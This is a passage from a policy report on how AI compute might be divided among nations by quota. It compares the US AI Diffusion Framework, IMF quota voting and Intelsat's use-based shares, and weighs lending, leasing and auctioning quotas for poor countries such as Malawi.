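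According to *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024), karma schemes suit allocations that repeat often and continue indefinitely, and where payment in money would be inappropriate. Hourly lending of chips fits these conditions well, except perhaps the one about money. A ten-year move to target shares happens only once, so karma points would not help with it.

Machine learning may divide computing power even more efficiently. *Trading Utility for Dynamic Fairness in Multiple Resource Division with Sequential Demand* (2026) trained a neural network to divide several resources as demand changed. On records of real demand, users got substantially more benefit than under established rules, with about the same fairness. But a weighted average is much easier for governments to check, which matters a good deal in a treaty between rivals. They would accept the network more readily for reallocating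 idle chips than for setting shares.

### Which guarantees carry over to states

These results apply best when the IOCCR lends chips it already holds. Like a cloud operator, it would own the machines, see the demand and allocate the chips itself, so the rule against waste would work as it does in a data centre.

The guarantee of an equal slice is much less attractive to the United States. In the computer models, users usually start with nothing, so their natural alternative to sharing is a fixed slice of someone else's machine. The United States would start with 72% of the world's compute and could keep it instead of sharing. Economists have studied problems in which each party starts with its own goods, but in those problems the parties exchange goods through a market, as *Redividing the Cake* notes, and the goods are not redistributed by population.

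Honesty is also harder to guarantee between rivals. The proofs assume that each user cares only about its own work. If China benefited from slowing down American research, it might request chips it didn't need just to keep them from the United States, and no rule in this literature is designed to prevent that. Under a credit system, China would at least have to use up credits to do this. In the 2022 karma model, though, each competition is between two anonymous users drawn at random from a large population, but a few dozen governments that know each other could take turns and bid together against an outsider.

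Credits would also require trust in whoever has the chips. When Nepal lends its chips, it gets only a promise of compute later. If most of the chips were in the United States and that country left the system, Nepal would lose its savings along with its quota.

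## What happens when the leading state shapes the quotas

A state with most of the chips would probably have most of the influence over the quota formula too. The United States has been in a similar position before. In January 2025 it set compute caps for most countries on its own. Since the 1940s it has been the largest member of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which gives every member a quota. In 1964 it took a majority share in Intelsat, the consortium that ran the first commercial communications satellites. The IMF divides money and votes, and Intelsat divided the ownership of satellites, so both are only analogies for compute. But their members spent decades on the problem of how to change shares when the largest member stands to lose, which MSADS leaves open.

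### The same cap for India and Luxembourg

The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 is the closest any government has come to compute quotas by country. It sorted countries into tiers. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* lists 18 exempt allies, including Canada, France and Japan, and about 120 countries with caps. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were among the adversaries that could not buy the restricted chips.

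The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP). This is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its rating is

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

Each capped country could import up to 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, over the three years from 2025 to 2027. The cap did not depend on population or need. The table compares it with the earlier illustrative quotas, which divided a pool of 10 million H100-equivalents equally among the world's people.

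| | Population | Cap under the Framework | Cap per 1,000 people | Quota by population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.46 billion | 50,000 | 0.03 | 1,780,000 |
| Kenya | 57 million | 50,000 | 0.9 | 69,500 |
| Luxembourg | 680,000 | 50,000 | 74 | 830 |

Under the cap, Luxembourg could have imported more compute per person than the United States has now, though it was unlikely to want that much. India would have reached its limit with a single large data centre. The cap also only limited imports and did not entitle any country to chips.

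A fixed cap also becomes a smaller share of the world's AI compute as the total grows. When the rule came out, 50,000 H100s were roughly 1% of the total. If the total keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, they will be about 0.03% of it by the end of 2027.

Governments could double their cap to about 100,000 H100s by signing an agreement with Washington that aligned their export controls, energy policy and technology security with American policy. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s needed no licence and didn't count towards the cap.

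Companies that passed security checks had separate, larger limits. A cloud company from the United States or an exempt ally could get a general authorisation to build data centres in most of the world, but it had to keep at least 75% of its AI compute in the United States and the exempt countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. If Microsoft had a million H100-equivalents, it would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could have put at most 70,000 in Malaysia. A company based in a capped country could apply for a different authorisation, whose limit rose every quarter to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027 and was the only part of the system that adjusted on a schedule.

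The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes American export controls, justified these controls in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* as necessary to protect national security and foreign policy interests. Officials worried that China would get chips through third countries, and that advanced models would help hostile states with weapons and cyberattacks. They also wanted AI to spread, but on American terms. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm's note to its clients, sums up both aims as "metered access".

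The tiers roughly followed security ties, but Poland and Portugal had caps despite belonging to NATO, so some European Union members were capped and others were not. Trust in a country's ability to stop chips from being diverted seems to have mattered too. The placement limits would have legally required the companies that build most of the world's data centres to keep something close to the existing distribution.

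### From caps to case-by-case bargains

Companies never had to comply with the rule. BIS (2025) had given exporters 120 days to prepare, and in May 2025, two days before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration objected that the rule would burden American companies and harm relations with the dozens of countries given second-tier status.

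The caps were never in force, so nobody knows how much they would have entrenched the American lead. The lead grew without them, and the American share of the world's compute was still rising in the first half of 2026. American money, electricity and demand for AI were evidently enough to keep most new chips in the United States.

At first, deals with individual governments replaced the caps. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates reached a preliminary agreement that would reportedly let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The Framework would have allowed a tenth of that number over three years. In return, the Emirates agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as powerful as those at home. Nigeria, which has far more people but less money, couldn't have made that offer.

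In January 2026 the Commerce Department opened a route for selling Nvidia's H200, a more powerful successor to the H100, to China. One condition was that Chinese customers could get no more than half the amount sold to American customers. This is a kind of dynamic quota, because the limit rises whenever Americans buy more. But it also guarantees the United States, the leading state, at least twice as many H200s as China, however many are sold.

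Later rules dealt mainly with indirect access. On 31 May BIS confirmed that subsidiaries of Chinese companies, wherever they are based, need a licence for advanced chips. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump officials disputed whether these subsidiaries had ever had a gap to use.

The largest change came on 19 November, when a new rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Framework. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, counted across all linked data centres. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop customers from getting around existing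 restrictions by renting chips in third countries.

Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that the chips will end up in China. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company needs Washington's permission to do the same. Counting chips by host country would credit both data centres to Malaysia. The new rule has no national cap, but it favours American ownership of compute abroad, which the Framework's country caps would not have measured.

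The rule is open for comments until 19 January 2027 and may change again. In under two years, the United States announced country caps, abandoned them and adopted a different system without any other country having a vote.

### The American veto at the IMF

At the IMF, other countries do have votes. An IMF quota determines how much money a member must contribute, and guides how much it can borrow. It also accounts for most of a member's votes, though each member gets the same small number of basic votes as well. According to the IMF, the formula gives a weight of 50% to gross domestic product (GDP), 30% to openness, 15% to economic variability and 5% to reserves. In full, it is

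calculated quota share ∝ (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each variable is the country's share of the world total. Openness measures payments to and from other countries, variability measures swings in trade income and capital flows, and reserves are mostly foreign currency and gold. The exponent slightly favours small economies, so a country that scores 100 times as high as another inside the brackets has a calculated quota only 79 times as large.

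Variability comes closest to measuring need, since a country with unstable income is more likely to need a loan. But the formula uses the absolute size of the swings, so large economies score highly on that too. The formula doesn't include population. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) lists India with 2.75% of quotas and Belgium with 1.35%, although India has over 120 times as many people. Nigeria's quota is smaller than Denmark's.

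The formula doesn't determine actual quotas. China's quota share is 6.40%, roughly half what the formula gives it. Members with 85% of the votes must agree to change quotas, and the United States has about 16%, so it can block any change by itself. Japan and China, the next largest members, each have less than half as much and would need allies to block one. Adopting a new formula also requires 85% of the votes (Boston University, 2025).

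When the IMF began, the United States had about a third of the votes. Its share has since halved, but it still has its veto because members raised the majority for major decisions from 80% to 85% as the American share fell towards 20%. A leading state can therefore lose votes without losing as much control. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, points out that a member's share of votes can differ from its voting power, and suggests that changing the threshold could partly correct the mismatch. If the threshold went back to 80%, the other members could outvote the United States. But lowering it would require an amendment to the IMF's founding treaty, and amendments also need 85% of the votes.

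The IMF's 2010 quota reform is the best evidence of how a veto works in practice. Members agreed to double total quotas and move about six percentage points to emerging and under-represented economies. China's share would rise from 4.0% to 6.4%, while the American share would fall only from 17.7% to 17.4%, leaving the veto intact. The United States had helped negotiate the reform and the Obama administration supported it, but Congress delayed it for five years by not approving it until December 2015. The IMF dates the new quotas from 26 January 2016.

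Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, call this the last successful reform and judge that it did not change relative shares significantly. That is fair for most members, though China's share rose by more than half. A 2003 paper by IMF staff explained that change is slow because members are reluctant to accept a smaller share and the 85% rule lets large members refuse one.

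### A larger total with the same shares

Growth in total quotas gives the IMF regular chances to change members' shares without cutting any member's quota, but members may choose not to use them, as in the latest review. In December 2023, governors with 92.86% of the votes approved a 50% increase (IMF, 2023). It would add 238.6 billion special drawing rights (SDRs, the IMF's unit of account), worth about $320 billion. Every member's quota would rise by the same percentage, so every share would stay the same.

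Suppose members had instead divided the increase by population. If the old total is 100, the new total is 150, and a country's new share is

(old share + 50 × share of world population) ÷ 150

India's share would have risen from 2.75% to 7.8%. The American share would have fallen from 17.4% to 13%, even though the United States would have contributed more money and no member's quota would have shrunk. But 13% is too little for a veto, so dividing a single round of quota increases by population would have ended American control over later rounds. This suggests that a leading state may resist a smaller share even when its absolute amount keeps rising, because votes depend on shares.

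Even the increase with unchanged shares has stalled. It needs written consent from members with 85% of quotas, and by 29 October 2025 the IMF had consents for 72.78%. The United States had not consented. All other members together hold about 82.6%, so the increase cannot take effect without US consent. Lawder and Shalal of Reuters wrote in April 2026 that Congress had failed to approve the increase despite support from Treasury secretaries of both parties. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) published a proposal that would have authorised the American part, 41.5 billion SDRs. In October, *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* reported that the Treasury was still working to secure approval.

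The increase requires a large financial commitment and few voters care about it, which seems a more likely cause of the repeated delays than a wish to defend American power, since the deal keeps the US veto. A compute treaty that needed new consent for every revision would give Congress the same opportunity to delay, and the chips at stake would attract far more attention than SDRs.

The next review, due to end in 2028, is supposed to change quota shares. Boston University's *The IMF’s 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula* argues that it must, because emerging and developing economies have 60% of world GDP but 40% of the votes. Members had planned to produce possible approaches by June 2025, but the Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC Chair statement analysis Spring Meetings 2025* (2025) criticized them for postponing the work to 2026 and reducing it to a set of principles.

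Those principles came out in April 2026. The IMF (2026) says that quotas should better reflect members' positions in the world economy and protect the shares of the poorest, and that reform should be gradual, with no single review changing any member's share excessively. There is still no new formula. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that the US Treasury wants one and supports shares that reflect economic weight. That could raise China's quota considerably, but the Treasury hasn't offered to give up the US veto.

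The IMF's treaty requires a general review of quotas at least every five years, but governors only have to propose a change if they think it appropriate. A review can therefore leave quotas unchanged, as the one that ended in early 2020 did.

### How Intelsat's shares followed use

The American share fell much further at Intelsat, where members eventually agreed to recalculate shares every year.

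Eleven countries founded the consortium in August 1964 to build a worldwide satellite system for telephone calls and television. Most acted through their national telephone authorities, and the United States acted through Comsat, a private company that Congress had authorised two years earlier. Members set their shares by forecasts of telephone traffic and hard bargaining. Comsat got 61%, western Europe 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia together 8.5%. Each member's share determined its investment and its votes. Comsat also managed the system.

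At first the rules protected the American majority. New members could reduce the founders' shares by at most 17%, so Comsat's could not fall below

61% × 0.83 ≈ 50.6%

Major decisions needed the votes of Comsat, which represented the United States, and at least 12.5% from other members. The United States could therefore block any major decision, but it needed some outside support to pass one.

However, the founders had agreed that these arrangements were temporary and that talks on permanent ones would start within a few years. Members signed the permanent agreements in August 1971, and they came into force in February 1973. Under the new rule,

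investment share = member's use of the satellites ÷ all members' use

Intelsat recalculated each member's share once a year, and no vote was necessary. A member whose share had risen paid for the increase, and a member whose share had fallen got money back. If the system was worth $500 million and Brazil's share rose from 2% to 3%, Brazil would owe $5 million.

The agreements also capped each member at 40% of the board's votes, however large its investment. Important decisions needed either two-thirds of the weighted votes, from at least four board members, or the support of all but three board members regardless of their weight, so even a member with 40% could be outvoted.

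Comsat's share had fallen to around half by the early 1970s as more countries joined. It was about a quarter by the early 1980s and about a fifth by the late 1990s. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

The United States agreed to this partly because a satellite system was of little use without partners. Every international call needed a ground station at the other end, where foreign governments controlled most of the telephone networks and could refuse to connect. American officials also wanted one worldwide system under western leadership before the Soviet Union could build a rival, and other members' investment reduced the cost. Comsat had little reason to fight for a large share as other countries used the system more, because it would have had to pay an equally large share of the costs.

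American advantages outside the formula made the concession easier. The United States had the only suitable rockets, and American companies built most of the satellites. In the 1970s, the United States agreed to launch Symphonie, a French and West German communications satellite, only on condition that the two countries would not use it commercially. Europe later developed its own rocket, Ariane, partly because of that experience. A compute quota could leave the United States with a similar advantage if countries shared the use of chips while American companies continued to design them.

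The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat, the international satellite network. It had little international telephone traffic, so Intelsat's formula would have given it very little say, and in 1971 it helped found a separate system, Intersputnik. A state that expects to be strong but scores poorly on the chosen measure has good reason to do the same. Under a compute quota, that state could be the United States if the measure were population, or China if it were current use.

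### What happens if nobody agrees

The main difference between the IMF and Intelsat is that when members could not agree on anything new, IMF shares stayed the same, while Intelsat shares after 1973 continued to change with members' use of the system.

| | AI Diffusion Framework | IMF | Intelsat after 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the formula | The US government alone | Members with 85% of the votes | All members, through a treaty |
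| What shares depend on | Security ties, with equal caps for most countries | Economic size, adjusted by bargaining | Use of the satellites |
| Automatic revision | Only for some companies' limits | None, only a review at least every five years | Every year |
| Can the United States block a change? | It decides every change | Yes, with about 16% of the votes | Not the yearly recalculation |
| American share | Not fixed by the rule | From about a third of votes to a sixth in 80 years | From 61% to about a quarter in 20 years |

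A supermajority requirement protects whichever outcome is the default. Suppose votes in the IOCCR were proportional to compute, and each step from present holdings to target shares needed 85% of the vote. On the earlier ten-year path from 75% to 4.2%, the United States could block every step until its share fell below 15% in the ninth year. If the treaty instead contained the whole path and stopping it took 85% of the vote, the United States could not stop the redistribution without support from countries that were gaining compute.

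An automatic path makes the original agreement much harder to reach. At the IMF, the United States can sign a promise of future reform and decide later whether to honour it, but under an automatic path it would have to make almost the whole concession at the start. Intelsat's founders dealt with this problem by giving the United States a protected majority for the first years and reopening the terms later. The same approach might work for compute, but a leader that used those years to build a decisive advantage in AI would have much less reason to negotiate afterwards.

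Measuring use would also work differently for AI than for satellites. An international telephone call counted as use for both countries it connected, so when Americans called abroad more, other members' use rose too. As long as the satellites carried mainly international traffic, no country could account for much more than half of it for long. AI use has no such limit, because an American company can use an American data centre to answer questions from American customers, and none of that use counts for any other country. If compute shares followed use, the United States might keep most of the pool indefinitely, and countries without chips would have little use to report.

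Intelsat's members paid for every circuit they used, and a larger share brought a larger bill for investment, so they were less tempted to inflate their use than governments with a compute quota would be. Giving poor countries free chip-hours would remove that restraint, but charging them the full cost would defeat much of the quota's purpose.

Members of the IMF and Intelsat also gave up less than compute quotas would require. IMF quotas affect loans and votes, and Intelsat's satellites carried calls while the American armed forces had their own satellites. Neither institution required the United States to give up anything its generals thought might decide a war. Intelsat also started with almost nothing in orbit, so its members were dividing a system they had yet to build. American companies have already bought most of the world's AI chips, so compute quotas would have to begin with taking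 control of those chips or paying their owners.

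## Unused quotas, trading and sharing AI without quotas

A population quota would give the poorest countries far more compute than they could use at first. Malawi has about 22 million people, so its share of a pool of 10 million H100-equivalents would be about 27,000. But fewer than half of the people in low-income countries have electricity. Malawi could let its unused computing time lapse, lend it or sell it. If it sold most of its quota every year, it might do just as well with money or finished AI services instead of a quota.

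### What a country needs before it can use compute

To use AI, people need electricity, an internet connection, a device and basic skills. Low-income countries are short of all four. Most of the figures in the table come from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), but those for internet use and digital skills come from its *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025).

| | Low-income countries | High-income countries |
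|---|---|---|
| People with electricity | under 50% | nearly 100% |
| People who use the internet | 27% | 93% |
| Internet speed (megabits per second) | under 25 | over 300 |
| Basic fixed broadband, as a share of monthly income | 29% | about 1% |
| Adults with a mobile phone | 63% | 95% |
| Typical smartphone, as a share of monthly income | about 60% | about 4% |
| People with basic digital skills | under 5% | 66% |

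If Malawi's chips were on an IOCCR site abroad, Malawi wouldn't have to power them. At home they would need roughly 18 megawatts day and night, based on what the world's AI chips drew in early 2026. About three-quarters of firms in sub-Saharan Africa report power cuts. But people who are offline can't use chips abroad. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) reports that nearly a third of rural schools in the region lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet access. An online AI tutor could therefore work dependably in fewer than a third of those schools, however large the quota.

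People also need skills to use free computing time. Cloud companies often give credits to start-ups and researchers, but the World Bank found that these frequently go underused in developing countries, mainly because too few people know how to set up and manage the work. Using AI doesn't guarantee a benefit either. In a trial in Kenya, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 improved the results of small businesses that were already doing well but worsened the results of those with weak management.

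Many languages lack the data to make AI work well in them. Most African languages have less than ten hours of audio that is clearly licensed for developers to use. More can be added cheaply. In Malawi, a local project used 15 agreements with media companies and government agencies to increase the usable audio in Chichewa, the country's most widely spoken language, from about 35 hours to over 10,000. The World Bank gives a preliminary cost of less than $10 an hour, which comes to under $100,000. The same money would buy about three H100-equivalents at the cost per H100-equivalent of Colossus 2, the data centre in Memphis.

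Besides the price of AI, companies in some developing countries struggle to get foreign currency or use a credit card to pay a foreign provider. A quota that was free to its users would remove these obstacles, though they would still have to buy phones and electricity.

A government can use some AI even if most of its citizens are offline. Governments in poorer countries already use it for early-warning systems and for analysing maps and satellite images. However, they rely mostly on predictive models, which usually need much less compute than chatbots, so this work would use little of a quota.

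Conditions can also improve quickly. When Kenya removed a 16% tax on mobile handsets, purchases more than tripled. A country that uses little of its quota one year may need much more of it five years later.

### Letting unused time lapse, or lending it

Suppose Malawi can make good use of 5,000 of its 27,000 H100-equivalents. The other 22,000 would provide 193 million chip-hours a year.

The simplest rule is that Malawi loses any computing time it doesn't use. If nobody else may use that time, the chips stand idle. If the IOCCR offers it to any member that wants it, most will probably go to richer countries, because they have the users and engineers to use it right away. Malawi would in effect be giving South Korea free computing time. But the rule needs almost no bookkeeping, and it prevents governments from selling their people's share.

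Under a lending rule, Malawi would get credit for its unused chip-hours and could claim them back later. Credit works well when countries take turns being short of compute, but Malawi would have a surplus every year. After five years it would be owed 965 million chip-hours. To use them all in one year, it would need 110,000 H100-equivalents on top of its quota, about four times the quota. The IOCCR would have to find that capacity while other members were using it, and several low-income countries might call in their credits at about the same time.

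Lending does have one surprising advantage, because the time may be more useful when it is returned. If, every year, better methods triple the work a chip can do, an hour that Malawi lends in 2026 and gets back in 2028 will do nine times as much work. But this only helps Malawi if the quota system lasts until then and the country has found uses for the time.

### Selling it

Selling the time would bring in money straight away. The table shows a one-year lease from Malawi to South Korea, with invented prices. An extra chip-hour is worth $0.20 to Malawi, which has few uses for it, and $2.50 to South Korea. They agree on a price of $1. The IOCCR pays the running costs, and both countries get their quotas free.

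| | Malawi | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Quota (H100-equivalents) | 27,000 | 63,000 |
| Compute available after the lease | 5,000 | 85,000 |
| Payment | receives $193 million | pays $193 million |
| Value of the computing time | gives up $39 million | gains $482 million |
| Net gain | $154 million | $289 million |

Both countries gain, and no chips need to move. Malawi could spend the money on what it needs to use AI, such as power lines and teacher training. Still, $193 million is only about $9 a year for each Malawian. At a price of $0.30 an hour, Malawi's net gain would fall to $19 million.

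Leasing out a quota would probably be easier for a poor country than selling compute from its own data centres. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) models trade in compute among 85 countries. About 90% of the cost is hardware, which sells at world prices, so production costs differ by only 12–20% between countries. Higher borrowing costs or a buyer's distrust of the local courts can easily cancel out the benefit of cheap electricity. A gap of ten percentage points in the cost of capital adds about $0.29 per chip-hour, roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model, but has only 5 megawatts of data centres. A lease avoids most of these problems. If South Korea leased Malawi's quota, it would rent time on the IOCCR's machines and wouldn't need to trust Malawi's courts or power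 grid.

### How the compute could flow back to the leader

One objection to trading is that it would return the compute to the countries that have most of it now. If quotas were based only on population, the United States would get 4.2% of the pool, and the countries outside the United States, China and the European Union would together get 73.3%. If those countries leased half of their quotas to American companies, the American share would rise to about 41%.

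They would at least be paid for it. At $1 an hour, American companies would owe them $32 billion a year. Economists have long known that when trade is cheap and easy, the initial distribution of a resource mostly determines who gets paid, while the resource goes to whoever will pay most. That is a good result if the quota is meant to make poor countries richer, but it largely defeats a quota meant to keep one state from becoming much more powerful than the rest.

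The harm would be smaller under MSADS, because the buyer could use the leased time only to run the IOCCR's models on approved tasks. But holding 41% of the pool would be dangerous if monitoring failed. Leases could also give the buyer influence over the seller. A government that relied on American lease payments for part of its budget would find it hard to vote against the United States in the IOCCR.

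Limits on sales could prevent much of this. One such limit would require each country to keep a minimum share of its quota for use at home. If Malawi had to keep half, it could lease 13,500 H100-equivalents instead of 22,000, which would cost it $74 million a year. The compute it could no longer lease would stand idle until Malawi found users or lent the time for credit. A minimum that started at a fifth of the quota and rose as more people came online would cost much less.

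A limit on buyers addresses the problem of power more directly. If no country could use more than twice its own quota, the United States could use at most 8.4% of the pool. Poor countries would earn less under this limit too, because shutting out the largest customer lowers the price, but they could still sell to everyone else. The limit would be hard to enforce, because South Korean companies could lease Malawi's time and use it to serve American customers.

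Leases should also be short. A government that is about to lose an election, or is deep in debt, might otherwise sell ten years of its country's quota for cash and leave its successors with none.

### Two permit schemes for companies

Two proposals from early 2026 would create markets in AI computation. Neither gives countries a share.

*AI Cap-and-Trade*, by Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi, covers only inference. Companies above a certain size would get free allowances each year:

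allowance = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of operations the company performs. The benchmark is the power each operation should take. A regulator can use the assistance factor to favour a company with clean electricity or penalise one that broke the rules. If a company uses 20% less power per operation than the benchmark and its assistance factor is 1, it will have a fifth of its allowance left over. It can sell this, save it for a later year, or use it to perform 25% more operations.

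The main result comes from a model of a single company that weighs the better performance it gets from more operations against their cost. In the model, *a* is the cost of an operation, *b* is the market price of the permission to perform one, and *k* sets how quickly extra computation improves performance. The company's best choice is:

without the scheme: (*k* ÷ *a*)^(1/(*k*+1)) operations

with the scheme: (*k* ÷ (*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1)) operations

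The second number is always smaller, because *b* is above zero. For example, if *k* and *a* are both 1 and *b* is 3, the company cuts its operations by half.

That is correct, but a tax of the same size would have the same effect, so it is a weak argument for trading in particular. The price is also assumed in the model rather than set by supply and demand. The scheme doesn't fix the total either, because companies that compute more get more allowances.

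The second formula doesn't include the size of the allowance. A company with a huge allowance therefore performs exactly as many operations as an otherwise identical company with a tiny one, because the first sells what it doesn't need and the second buys what it lacks. If countries behaved like these companies, a population quota with free trade would change who paid whom but not how compute was used. Real governments are short of cash and care about security, so they wouldn't behave quite like this, but the model shows why limits on trade matter so much.

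For training, Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposed a different scheme in February 2026. A regulator would cap the total compute for high-stakes training runs and auction permits for it. Riskier developers would need more permits:

permits needed = computation × risk multiplier

For example, to train a model using 10²⁶ operations, a developer with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8 would need permits for 8 × 10²⁵ operations. One with weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5 would need permits for 1.5 × 10²⁶, nearly twice as many. Independent evaluators would help set the multiplier, and random audits with rising penalties would discourage cheating. The auction revenue could pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that have none.

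Christoph admits that developers might split a run into pieces to stay below the threshold, and that monitoring could turn into government surveillance of private research. Another risk, for a country like Malawi, is that the price of a lease could crash if the pool of compute ever grew faster than demand. This happened in carbon trading, where the European Union issued too many permits at first and their price crashed, until regulators tightened the cap.

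Malawi would get no allowances under the first scheme, because it has no large AI company. Under the second, it might get help funded by the auction revenue, but it would have no claim to any compute. Either scheme could become a system of national quotas if governments received the permits and leased them to companies.

The IOCCR could also auction the whole pool and divide the money by population. At $1 an hour each, 10 million H100-equivalents would bring in $87.6 billion a year, or about $11 for each person in the world. Malawi's share would be about $235 million, roughly what it would earn by leasing out its entire quota, but with a quota it could choose to keep the compute.

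### Other ways of sharing AI

GovAI sorts the options for sharing AI into three groups: countries could share the resources that go into AI, access to finished systems, or the money made from AI. A compute quota is a way of sharing resources, as are several less ambitious arrangements.

| | What a country gets | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Time on foreign chips, at market prices | No data centre to build | The provider sets the price and terms |
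| Subsidised computing time | Vouchers or credits | Quick to start | Lasts only as long as the budget |
| Finished models | An AI service, or a model to download | Needs the least expertise | May suit local languages and needs poorly |
| Money | Cash, or projects that a fund pays for | Can go to whatever is most lacking | Usually depends on donors |
| Quota | A claim on compute | Doesn't depend on ability to pay | Needs an agreement between rival states |

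Remote access already works on a large scale. The World Bank says AI requires connectivity, compute, skills, and data that fit the local context, and that compute is the most traded of the four. It estimates that the United States supplies 87% of the world's exports of cloud computing. Distance matters mostly for work that needs an instant response, such as live speech recognition. In mid-2025, more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic came from middle-income countries. This supports an objection GovAI considers, that deliberate sharing may be redundant if the market will spread AI anyway. The market has done much less for low-income countries, which buy almost no American cloud services.

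Governments have subsidised computing power mainly for their own citizens. South Korea has given start-ups vouchers worth up to $33,000, which would pay for nearly four H100-equivalents for a year at the illustrative price of $1 an hour each. Several Chinese cities have offered $140,000 to $280,000. Such programmes can be useful, but the World Bank warns that they tend to favour established start-ups and prestigious universities and do nothing about the shortage of chips.

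A finished model can be offered as a service that a foreign company runs or as a file that anyone can download. Nobody can take back a downloaded file, so this is the most secure form of access for Malawi. For the same reason, it is also the riskiest form for everyone else if the model turns out to be dangerous. Small models can run on ordinary phones and computers, and the World Bank describes them helping doctors analyse health data. But the share of notable new models that developers release openly has been falling since 2020, so relying on downloads may become less useful.

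Money is the most flexible option. If Malawi's worst problem is electricity, it can spend the money on that. A donor can stop paying, but a treaty could make a share of auction revenue a permanent right.

### Adopting AI without buying data centres

Many development economists think poor countries should concentrate on using AI instead of owning the machines. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, points out that public debt is already high across much of the developing world. Governments therefore have little room for expensive AI industrial policies, and they often measure the full budget cost of these policies poorly. They can, however, improve governance and create conditions for businesses to use AI productively.

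The World Bank similarly advises countries to adopt existing AI tools first, then adapt them to local conditions, and only later try to advance the technology. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, said that developing countries don't need "large models or big data centers" to benefit. A data centre in a country without engineers, start-ups or affordable power may go unused.

This is a convincing case against a government in Malawi's position borrowing to build a large data centre. For comparison, Armenia's plan to install 50,000 GPUs is part of a $4 billion investment. The argument is weaker against a quota, because a country with a free quota on shared machines wouldn't have to borrow. Still, it suggests that compute is rarely a low-income country's most pressing shortage, and that Malawi might reasonably prefer $193 million to 22,000 chips.

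### Access without control

The main argument against relying on remote access is that it leaves a country dependent on those who control the AI. A foreign provider can raise its prices once hospitals and schools have built their work around its service. Its home government can restrict exports, and American policy on AI chips has changed repeatedly since the start of 2025. Data held in a foreign data centre also come under foreign law. GovAI warns that a powerful state could use shared AI to pressure weaker states into policies against their interests.

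This argument has considerable merit, but it doesn't show that every country should own its chips. The World Bank considers "AI sovereignty" expensive and not always effective. A country with chips at home would still have to import replacements, and an enemy could reach those chips more easily. In the first days of Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine moved essential government data to cloud providers abroad as missiles and drones disrupted its own data centres.

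Competition between suppliers gives some protection. *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) describes how China, India and the Gulf states are giving countries of the Global South more choice of AI technology. This choice only helps if a country can switch suppliers, so the World Bank recommends rules that let users move their data and connect services from different providers. A small country may also get better terms if its government buys AI services in bulk.

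A "data embassy" is a compromise between foreign and domestic control. In 2017 Estonia set one up in a data centre in Luxembourg. Estonia owns the hardware, and an agreement with Luxembourg gives the site the same rights as a conventional embassy. Malawi could keep its quota on similar terms in a country it trusted. However, a host in an AI crisis might badly want 27,000 extra chips, whereas Luxembourg has little reason to seize backup copies of Estonian records.

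A quota on the IOCCR's machines would protect Malawi best against ordinary commercial pressure, since Malawi would have a legal claim and a vote and wouldn't face a sudden rise in price. The protection would be weakest in a serious conflict, when the host country might seize the machines.

### What the UN, China and India have offered

The United Nations, China and India have each promised to widen access to AI, but their main proposals don't give any country a fixed share of compute.

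The UN plans a global fund for computing power, skills and data. Secretary-General António Guterres gave its target as $3 billion at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. If all of it went on chips at the same unit cost as Colossus 2, it would buy about 94,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.5% of the 20 million in the world that spring. Contributions would be voluntary. GovAI thinks states could work out more ambitious ways of sharing in a UN forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

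China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China's accompanying action plan called for more data centres, computing power and clean electricity around the world, and for support for developing countries, but set no amounts. China has the chips and engineers to do more than the UN could with $3 billion. It also has an interest in sharing, because countries that build on Chinese technology may become closer partners. The United States has the same interest in making its own offers.

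Dozens of countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration that concluded the New Delhi summit. It refers to a charter on spreading access to basic AI resources, but the charter is voluntary. India had done more at home, where by the time of the summit its government was offering some 38,000 GPUs to Indian researchers and start-ups for less than a dollar an hour. Even if every GPU counted as a full H100, that would be about 2% of India's quota in the population example, and the programme doesn't help start-ups in other countries, such as Malawi.

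## Why the leading state might accept or refuse

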